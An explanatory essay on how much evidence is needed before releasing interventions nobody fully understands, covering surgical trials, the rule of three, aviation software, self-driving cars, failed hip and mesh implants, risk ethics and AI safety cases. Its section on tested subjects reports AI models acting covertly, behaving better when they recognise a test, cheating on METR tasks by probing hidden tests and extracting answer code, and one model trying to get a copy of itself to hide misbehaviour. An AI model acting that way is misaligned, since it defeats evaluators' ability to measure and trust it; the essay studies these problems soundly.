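The philosopher Benjamin Freedman pointed out in 1987 that almost no trial could meet the widely assumed requirement that a doctor may randomise patients only if she personally regards the evidence as exactly balanced. A hunch or a few good results early in the trial would upset that balance.

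He proposed "clinical equipoise" instead, which exists when experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A surgeon who firmly prefers one treatment can still offer her patients the trial in good conscience if she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the other, because a patient who had happened to see one of them would have received that treatment anyway. The trial should be large enough to settle the disagreement.

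An ethics committee can therefore approve a trial that a convinced surgeon would refuse to join. The committee has to judge the state of expert opinion, and her confidence is only one part of it. She can stay out while her colleagues test whether she is right.

Freedman's argument justifies only part of placebo surgery. If experts disagree about whether to operate on arthritic knees, it is fair not to operate on some patients. But no expert recommends cutting the skin and stopping there, so equipoise can't justify the cut. To justify it, researchers need something like Horng and Miller's argument from the value of the knowledge gained.

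Equipoise can also be missing where a trial would be most useful. Uncontrolled results may persuade nearly every surgeon that a useless operation works, leaving no disagreement for the trial to settle. Savulescu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining equipoise as a lack of unbiased evidence that the operation is effective. A committee could then approve a placebo trial even if every surgeon was certain of the result, as long as that certainty came from watching patients get better.

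## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Moseley's trial needed only 180 patients to show that washing out an arthritic knee does little for pain, because nearly every patient had pain to measure. Rare harms are much harder to detect. If an operation kills one patient in a thousand, a trial of 180 patients has an 84% chance of recording no deaths. When nobody knows how an intervention works, its promoter may have little evidence against rare failures except a clean trial record like this one.

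### The rule of three

Let f be the chance that a single trial ends in failure, where a trial could be an operation, a flight or a program's answer to a question. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. If an operation kills 10% of patients, a surgeon has a 4% chance of getting through 30 operations without a death (0.9³⁰). If it kills 5%, the chance is 21%. Thirty operations without a death are therefore good evidence against a death rate above 10%, but only weak evidence against a rate of 5%.

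Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so:

**f ≈ 3/n**

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
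| 30 | About 10% | 100 million |
| 300 | About 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | About one in a million | 1,000 |

The last column matters for anything that people use on a large scale. A failure rate of one in a million is nearly negligible for an operation that surgeons perform 500 times a year, but a program that answers a billion questions would fail about a thousand times at that rate.

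In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to keyhole surgery, which was then spreading quickly. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the upper limit for the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. One of the papers had called the keyhole operation "the method of choice" for appendicitis, and Eypasch and colleagues thought such a claim premature or even irresponsible if it relied on a single study. Pooling the series would lower the limit, but the lower limit would be valid only if surgeons who had caused such an injury were as likely to publish as those who had not.

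The limit is the highest failure rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% would then take about 470 trials instead of 300.

The rule of three also shows how much testing the earlier comparison of benefit and harm requires. If B is now the benefit of each successful use and H the harm of each failure, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm when the failure rate is below B/(B + H). Showing this by testing alone takes about 3(B + H)/B trials without a failure. That is about 300 trials if a failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, and about three million if it does a million times as much.

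### Aircraft software

In the early 1990s, a common requirement for critical systems on airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This was reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each system. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and under the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system met the requirement.

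Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software met such a requirement. They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about the program. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another t hours without one at:

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a 1% chance of running for another 99,000.

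Programmers can fix each fault as it appears, but reliability improves more and more slowly. In the test data for one command and control system, the running time needed to reach a given average time to the next failure was 22 times that average after 40 failures, and about 70 times after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so those that remain cause failures rarely, and removing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long run without failures.

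Computers have since become much faster, so engineers can simulate far more hours of use. Littlewood and Strigini welcome this in their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but point out that it raises doubts about the simulator and about whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. A shutdown system of a few lines of code is much easier to test than an air traffic control network.

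In 1993 they had also suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. Under British guidance for nuclear plants, designers were never to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged them to add separate safety equipment.

### Self-driving cars

Crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers.

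| What the test must show (95% confidence) | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, allowing for failures | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first figure again follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The second row also assumes that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

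The software researcher Derek Jones called this kind of calculation silly, because a company could use far more than 100 cars. He estimated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, enough to measure the death rate to within 20%. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that this changes the question, because a regulator has to decide whether to allow large numbers of cars onto the road, and Jones's fleet would already be there.

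The record of Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, supports both men. Waymo reports about 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 50. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million of the company's miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. It also finds 4% more crashes of all kinds in Austin, where the sample was small.

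This is strong evidence about injuries, but much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human driving would have led to only about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Small samples are also a problem in individual cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles, a distance in which typical drivers would have an average of 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. A driver no better than average would have a 30% chance of having none.

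Waymo collected these miles by running a taxi service, after regulators had allowed it on the road. Kalra and Paddock recommend a controlled form of this approach, with pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as results arrive. They also recommend simulation and tests of difficult situations, but expect some uncertainty to remain whatever developers do before release.

### Prior knowledge

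Testers usually know something about a program before they test it, and that knowledge can replace some of the testing. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior belief works like extra hours of failure-free testing. An observer who initially gives a program an even chance of lasting b hours should, after t₀ hours without a failure, give it an even chance of lasting b + t₀ hours. To reach a million hours with a 1,000-hour test, the observer must start at 999,000. The test adds only a thousandth of the final figure, so something else has to justify the rest.

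A good record with earlier products justifies only limited confidence in the next one. If a company's methods have met a target in all n of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the world incorrectly.

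Using two programs so that one can cover for the other helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If each fails once in 1,000 inputs and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program independently fails on a tenth of those and never on the others. Each still fails once in 1,000 inputs, but they fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

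Knowing the mechanism can greatly reduce the number of tests needed if it shows where failures will occur. Suppose a drug seriously injures 3% of people with a certain gene variant, which 1% of patients carry, and nobody else. The overall rate is 3 in 10,000, so ruling it out would take a trial of about 10,000 randomly chosen patients with no such injuries. If researchers know which variant matters, they can rule out a 3% injury rate among carriers with an injury-free trial of about 100 carriers. Engineers similarly load a bridge well beyond its expected traffic, because a bridge that holds 200 tonnes will normally hold 100. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software usually lacks this property. A program can handle a million large numbers and fail on a particular small one.

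If that knowledge is wrong, the testers lose this advantage and may not notice. In the drug example, a trial that recruited only carriers of the first harmful variant would not detect a second. TeGenero's monkey tests had the same weakness, because the company was confident that monkeys would react to its antibody as people do.

A mistake about the mechanism also affects every use at once. Suppose experts are 99% sure that a certain failure is impossible, and that if they are wrong it happens once in 1,000 uses. After 300 clean tests, the chance that they are wrong falls only from 1% to about 0.74%, because 300 clean tests were likely either way. Over a billion uses, the most likely result is no failures, but there is a 0.74% chance of about a million. The probability-weighted average is about 7,400 failures, though the actual number would almost never be close to that, so a regulator who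 looked only at the average could overlook the possibility of a disaster.

Ignoring what people already know can also mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when people combine several limits. Suppose an operation has ten possible complications, and none occurred in 300 patients. The rule gives a limit of 1% for each complication, and these add up to 10%, but the same 300 patients give a limit of 1% for the risk of any complication at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends that analysts be candid rather than conservative, using all the information they have and reporting the full range of uncertainty. A regulator can then add a safety margin openly, as Manson wanted.

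### Independent trials and realistic conditions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If one skilled surgeon performs all 300 operations, the results give little information about how other surgeons will do, a problem that arose when less experienced hospitals took up TaTME. Tests of AI models can violate the assumption more severely, because testers often generate many questions from a few templates. If 1,000 questions come from ten templates, and the model responds the same way to all 100 versions of each, the test amounts to ten trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 26%, not 0.3%.

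The calculation also assumes that test conditions match the conditions of actual use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program has no single reliability, since the same operating system fails much more often at some sites than at others. Strigini accepts that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful. If supporting a claim would take an impossible amount of testing even under perfect conditions, testing under worse conditions can't support it either.

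This assumption holds less well for general-purpose AI models, especially when users try to make them fail. A harmful answer might occur only once in ten million ordinary requests, but someone who finds the wording that produces it can use that wording every day and share it with others. The failure rate then depends on who is using the model, so a random sample of ordinary requests can't measure it.

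### When the subject responds to the test

Some products, unlike a bridge under a test load, behave differently when they are tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to turn their pollution controls fully on only when they detected an official emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have made the evidence look stronger without revealing these emissions.

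Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model can pick up something similar in training without anyone intending it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on training intended to stop models from acting covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule. After this training, OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. The improvement may therefore be smaller in ordinary use.

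Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 30 of 300 tests provide information about its ordinary behaviour, so passing all 300 rules out only failure rates above about 10%, instead of those above about 1%. If it recognises every test, the results provide no information about its ordinary behaviour. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

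A model can also cheat on a test. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced in June as the company's new flagship. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

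METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
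| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

None of these scoring methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring cheating attempts as failures could underestimate its ability. Scoring them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It relied partly on OpenAI's other test results and on the general trend in AI when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of rival models.

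Time horizon measures a model's ability, not how often it does harm, so these figures don't give a failure rate. But they show that a tester's decision about how to treat the model's response to the test can matter more than the number of tasks. Even the narrowest interval in the table spans a factor of eight, and the choice of scoring method changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

METR also noticed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that people had caught such obvious misconduct, since this suggests they would also catch something worse. It would be more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before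 publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR's worry follows from basic probability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 90% chance that a new model is safe and a 10% chance that it misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it. The model would pass every test in either case, so the evaluators should still put the second possibility at 10% after a thousand clean tests, or after a million more. They need evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as records of how the model behaves in the developer's own daily work. METR concludes that a conventional evaluation before release can't provide this evidence, because getting it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

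## Who bears the risk, and can a release be undone?

Some risk of harm remains after any affordable amount of testing, and somebody has to bear it. A dying patient may agree to an operation that nobody can explain, but people who live downwind of a new chemical plant have usually not agreed to the risk. The rule p < B/(B + H) leaves out two things that affect how much proof it is fair to demand: whether the people at risk have agreed to it, and whether anyone can stop the harm once it appears.

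### Imposing a risk on other people

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is vented. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Most people would probably judge the case differently if the repairman volunteered.

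Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, and asks what can override it. The right can't be absolute, because anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance of killing a pedestrian. Ignoring risks below some cut-off looks arbitrary, since people who believe in property rights don't excuse the theft of a penny. Requiring everyone's permission would let any resident veto every driver and every neighbour's coal fire. Asking what people would agree to in an imaginary negotiation doesn't settle the matter, because the negotiators might use different rules for deciding under uncertainty, such as maximin or expected value.

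He then works through five possible rules.

| A person may be put at risk only if | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. A greater benefit to somebody outweighs the risk | One person can suffer for another's gain |
| 2. A greater benefit to her outweighs it | All car traffic would have to stop, since most strangers' driving does nothing for her |
| 3. Rule 2 holds, or several people run the same risk in a system that benefits her | People could not exchange different risks, such as fumes from factories that make different products |
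| 4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and gain almost nothing |
| 5. That system is also equitable | Hansson's own proposal, which he admits needs more detail |

Hansson's fifth rule requires a company to justify exposing each particular person to risk, whereas ordinary risk analysis requires it to show that the total benefits outweigh the total risks.

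Suppose a product is worth 10 to each of a million users but gives each of the factory's 1,000 neighbours a 1% chance of losing 5,000. The total benefit is 10 million and the expected loss is only 50,000, so the product passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But each neighbour loses 50 on average and may gain nothing. The company could pay each of them 60 in advance and spend less than 1% of the total benefit. If the chance of harm from an unexplained intervention is unknown, nobody can calculate such a payment, so compensation would have to come after the harm, from money set aside beforehand.

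*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and looks for ethically problematic combinations. An adult who chooses to have an operation has all three roles. A company that releases a product makes the decision and benefits, but other people may bear much of the risk.

Some philosophers reach a similar view through the harm principle, which allows governments to restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes attempts to extend this principle to plausible harms of unknown probability, especially irreversible harms and those that no payment can fully make up for.

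### Consent to an unknown risk

Informed consent normally means that a patient agrees to a treatment after hearing what could go wrong and how often. It can fail even when doctors know the risk. According to *First Do No Harm* (2020), the report of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review, about 10% of babies exposed to the epilepsy drug valproate during pregnancy are likely to have physical birth defects, and 40% to have delayed development or autism. British regulators launched new warning materials in February 2016, but a survey that October found that only 20% of women on the drug knew the risks. The children, who bear much of the harm, could not have consented to it.

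Better communication could have solved much of that problem, but a surgeon can't warn a patient about failure modes that nobody knows about yet. The surgeon can still say how many people have had the operation, how long they have been followed, and what their results rule out. If all 30 previous patients survived, the true death rate could still be as high as 10%. The surgeon can also explain who will watch for harm, who can stop the operations, whether anyone can reverse them, and who will pay for further treatment. The patient then knows the terms on which she is taking an unknown risk.

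Patients may have to ask for this information. In comments published by her university, UCSF (2013), the cardiologist Rita Redberg advises them to ask whether researchers have studied the procedure in people like them and what the alternatives are.

Consent of this kind is worth less than ordinary informed consent, because nobody can weigh a harm that nobody has thought of, and a surgeon who believes in her operation may describe the unknown risks as small. Such consent is most convincing when the patient's condition limits what she can lose. Someone who will die within weeks can lose only those weeks, or spend them in more pain. A woman with stress incontinence, who leaks urine when she coughs or exercises, may have decades of fairly good health to lose. It is reasonable to demand stronger evidence before offering her an unexplained operation, even if both patients would consent.

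The American Right to Try Act fits this reasoning because it covers only patients with life-threatening illnesses. But doctors can exaggerate how desperate a patient's condition is, as Macchiarini did when he claimed to have acted in an emergency.

Consent normally includes the right to change one's mind, but a patient with a permanent implant may have no safe way to have it removed. She would then have to live with any problems doctors discover later.

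### The value of waiting

Economists have a way to measure the value of keeping a decision open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how valuable it will be. A government that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after developing it. This gives preservation an additional value, which economists call quasi-option value. According to the OECD, this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

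Suppose an intervention has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it produces 10 units of benefit a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If it is dangerous, it does 200 units of harm. A regulator can release it now, or spend a year finding out whether it is safe and then release it only if it is.

| Choice | If safe (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it irreversibly now | +100 | −200 | 40 |
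| Wait a year and learn the truth | +90 | 0 | 72 |
| Release it now and stop any harm after a year | +100 | −20 | 76 |

The rule p < B/(B + H) would allow the irreversible release, because 20% is below 100/300, or 33%. But the rule compares release with permanent refusal. Releasing the intervention now instead of next year gains only one year's benefit, worth 10, and still risks a loss of 200. Releasing now is better than waiting only if the chance of danger is below 10/(10 + 200), or about 4.8%. If someone can stop the harm after a year, so that the loss is only 20, the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 20), or 33%.

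Reversibility therefore makes a large difference to the standard of proof, but only if someone notices the harm in time. Suppose a dangerous intervention costs 20 for each year that people use it. If officials take n years to recognise the harm and stop it, immediate release is worth:

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20n = 80 − 4n

This exceeds 72, the value of waiting, only if n is less than 2. If recognition takes five years, immediate release is worth 60.

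Waiting is useful only if people learn something. If the regulator waited a year, learned nothing and released the intervention anyway, the expected value would be 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 200 = 32. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting. Here learning is worth 40 (72 − 32), but waiting is worth only 32 more than immediate irreversible release (72 − 40), because a year's delay by itself lowers the expected value by 8.

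Waiting for the study can be worthwhile even if the study might miss a danger. If it detects a danger with probability d and never gives a false alarm, waiting is worth 32 + 40d, which is more than irreversible release if d exceeds 20%. But some harms appear only after an implant has spent years in someone's body. To learn about those, surgeons have to give the implant to a few people and follow them, as IDEAL recommends.

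Delay can be irreversible too. If a patient will die within the year without treatment, and the odds and payoffs are otherwise the same, immediate treatment is worth 40 and waiting is worth nothing.

### Metal-on-metal hips

Companies that sell a device on limited evidence often promise to watch for problems and withdraw it if necessary. This promise had a good chance of working for artificial hips, because several countries already kept national registries of joint replacements.

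DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made the ASR artificial hip, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Many older implants used plastic or ceramic surfaces. According to panish.law (2021), the website of an American law firm and so not a neutral source, the ASR shed metal debris and raised the levels of cobalt and chromium in patients' blood.

American law lets companies sell many moderate-risk medical devices by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device that regulators have already cleared. This process, known as 510(k), rarely requires clinical evidence for the new device. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR XL, the version for total hip replacement, back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The ASR XL combined a porous surface that bone could grow into, a metal-on-metal joint and an unusually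 large ball. The FDA compared these features with those of earlier devices, although no earlier device had combined all three.

Small differences can accumulate over many comparisons. If each device in a line may be 2% larger than the last, the device after 50 steps can be almost 2.7 times the size of the original. Each step may look reasonable even though nobody has tested anything like the final product.

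DePuy also made a resurfacing version, which covers the top of the thigh bone with a metal cap instead of replacing it. The FDA required a clinical study of this version and never approved it. But Redberg told UCSF that even premarket approval, the stricter route for devices, doesn't always involve a randomised trial.

Australia's registry had flagged the high failure rate of the ASR hip implant by 2007. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then the registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients needed the implant replaced within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip implants. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips of both types worldwide. At the 13% rate, about 12,000 would need replacing within five years, compared with at most about 3,000 at the rate for all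 hip implants.

The ASR hip implant had been on sale for about five years before the recall. With a delay that long, immediate release would be no better than waiting in the worked case. A better registry would not have removed the whole delay, because DePuy took years to act on the Australian figures. The recall stopped new implants but left existing ones in place. Removing one requires another major operation, which can't always restore the bone and muscle that metal debris has destroyed.

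Registries work best for harms that are easy to count, such as replacement operations. Hansson (2004) imagines three chemicals that each cause five extra cancers among 1,000 people.

| Chemical | Cancers normally expected | Cancers after exposure | What doctors can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost 0 | 5 | Who the victims are |
| B | 10 | 15 | A possible rise, but not who the victims are |
| C | 100 | 105 | Nothing that stands out from chance |

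Hansson thinks the rise caused by chemical B would be clearly detectable, but chance alone would produce 15 or more cases about 8% of the time. He estimates that studies can reliably detect only increases of 10% or more in the rate of a disease. For a disease that kills one person in ten, a 10% increase means one additional death per 100 people. Common proposals for an acceptable risk of death range from one in 100,000 to one in a million. A product could therefore do far more harm than most people would accept without anyone being able to detect it statistically.

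### Vaginal mesh

Surgeons used synthetic mesh to treat stress incontinence and to support pelvic organs that had dropped into the vagina (prolapse). In 2006, about 100,000 of the roughly 300,000 prolapse operations in the United States used mesh.

Pelvic mesh also reached the American market through its similarity to earlier devices. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces pelvic meshes to the ProteGen sling, which was cleared by comparison with a polyester hernia mesh. Nobody had tested the hernia mesh in the pelvic floor. ProteGen's maker withdrew the sling after complications that, according to *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*, included erosion in 10% of cases. But other companies could still sell meshes that had been cleared on the basis of their similarity to it.

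Sixty-one mesh devices ultimately relied on the hernia mesh or ProteGen. None had clinical trial evidence when the FDA cleared it, and randomised trials appeared a median of five years later. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research on devices more broadly, in which 4.3% of those cleared through 510(k) relied on a device under an ongoing recall. Devices whose predecessors had been recalled were also more likely to be recalled themselves.

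The FDA issued its first warning about vaginal mesh in October 2008, more than ten years after clearing ProteGen. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* describes a 2007 review that found better objective results after mesh repair of the front vaginal wall. But in 2011 the FDA concluded that complications were more common than expected and that mesh relieved prolapse symptoms no better than ordinary surgery. As with marrow transplants for breast cancer, better results on a measure doctors cared about had not improved patients' lives.

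In 2012 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study their meshes. A later analysis of 119 orders found that manufacturers had responded to 79 by ending sales and to 26 by changing the product's stated use. Only seven studies, covering 11 orders, were recruiting patients, and none had reported results. The orders took many products off the market but produced very little information for women who already had them. The FDA reclassified vaginal mesh for prolapse as high-risk in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it for that use.

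Withdrawal helped these women even less than it helped hip patients. Tissue grows through the mesh, so surgeons may be unable to remove all of it, and removal can't reliably cure nerve damage or chronic pain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* notes that the FDA's warnings concerned "long term and irreversible effects".

### What the Cumberlege review found

Cumberlege and her colleagues spent two years examining mesh, valproate and hormone pregnancy tests, and met more than 700 people, mostly women. They could not find out how many women had received pelvic mesh, or how many it had helped or injured. An audit of National Health Service records had left out private hospitals, and critics thought it understated long-term complications.

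Calculating a complication rate requires knowing how many women received mesh as well as how many reported injuries. If 1,000 women report chronic pain, the rate is 1% out of 100,000 treated, but 10% out of 10,000. Because treatment records were missing, doctors had no reliable long-term rate to give their patients, which also undermined consent.

The British Society of Urogynaecology says it launched an online database of these operations in 2007 (BSUG, 2024). But a database can't show the full extent of the harm if many patients are missing from it. Cumberlege and her colleagues also found that doctors greatly underreported harm to the national reporting system and dismissed many symptoms as normal "women's problems", so even a database that included every patient would have missed complications that doctors refused to recognise.

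The Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review recommended recording every implanted device in a central database at the time of the operation. It also recommended that the British regulator, which had no role before devices reached the market, approve them in stages and allow wider use as evidence accumulated. These changes would shorten the delay that makes immediate release so harmful in the worked case, and limit how many people are hurt during that delay.

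Cumberlege accepted that mesh had helped many women but denied that this justified harming women who had not been warned. Hansson similarly objects to adding up everyone's gains and losses. Cumberlege proposed a redress agency so that injured patients would not have to sue, with schemes that manufacturers could pay into as a condition of selling their products. The government rejected the agency in 2021. In 2024 the Patient Safety Commissioner, whose post Cumberlege had also proposed, recommended initial payments of £20,000 to women harmed by mesh.

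### Hosted AI models and published weights

An AI developer can host a model on computers it controls and let people send requests, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. If the figures in the worked case applied, hosting the model now would be worth 76, waiting a year would be worth 72, and publishing the weights now would be worth 40. The developer could reasonably host the model at once and withhold the weights until it knew more, provided it could recognise and stop any harm within two years. Outsiders can study and adapt a model whose weights are published, which could raise the value of releasing them. But withdrawing a hosted model would not return the savings that a fraudster had already stolen with its help. Users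 may have agreed to the developer's terms, but the fraud victim did not, so the developer needs stronger evidence for either kind of release than it would if only consenting users were at risk.

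## What can an AI developer show before release?

An AI developer that wants to release a capable model has to vouch for something it doesn't fully understand. Engineers write the training program, choose the data and decide which answers to reward, but they don't write the rules the finished model follows. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model performs well. This process produces the model's abilities, including some that nobody aimed for, and for the most part nobody can identify them by examining the weights.

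Developers can't list a model's failure modes either. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees trying out a model trained for long tasks ran into failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It could write those tests only after someone had seen the failures happen. Doctors who prescribe lithium don't know why it steadies mood, but they do know how it poisons people. The developer of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) lacks much of the knowledge of both why the model works and how it fails.

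### Safety cases

Several industries require a safety case for dangerous systems, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in industries such as energy and transport had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining whether its system was safe as a whole.

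*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example for an imaginary AI model.

| Part | What it contains | In the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its setting, and the conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff |
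| Objectives | What counts as safe enough | The chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million a year |
| Arguments | Claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives | The model isn't capable enough to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Support for each claim | Capability tests, attempts by outsiders to make the model misbehave, expert advice, and forecasts of later improvements |

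The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides. Everyone presumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, so the developer carries the burden of persuasion.

Testing alone could never show that the objective in the sketch is met, because under the rule of three that would take 30 million years of use without such an event. Nearly all the confidence has to come from the argument, and a mistake in the argument could go unnoticed for a long time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Such evidence is hard to collect when the accidents are rare.

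*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) puts the same burden on developers but has regulators set the standard of proof. A regulator would list the risks that matter and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper's example for biological weapons made with AI is one in 100,000. This would stop companies from choosing their own standard, but someone would still have to find a way to measure such a small probability.

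They want three kinds of technical evidence: how the model behaves, what happens inside it, and how its developer made it. They also treat poor understanding as itself a source of risk, and quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen unexpected erosion in the rocket seals on earlier flights that landed safely. Feynman argued that those landings proved little, because nobody understood the erosion well enough to rule out worse erosion next time.

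### The inability argument

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't do serious harm because it lacks the ability. For cyberattacks, the argument might run as follows:

1. Experts work out what help an attacker would need from a model to cause a disaster.
2. They draw a red line at a level of ability below that.
3. Testers try hard to get the model over the line, with good tools and instructions, and fail.
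4. The model falls short by enough to allow for improvements after release.
5. The model therefore can't cause the disaster, whatever its users ask for.

If a model can't write a serious attack, it won't produce one even for a criminal who gets past its safeguards. A developer can make this argument without explaining how the model works or relying on its good behaviour.

The third step is hard to establish. One success proves that a model has an ability, but failures may mean only that the testers lacked skill or the model held back. The first step could also be wrong if attackers combine the model with tools the experts did not consider.

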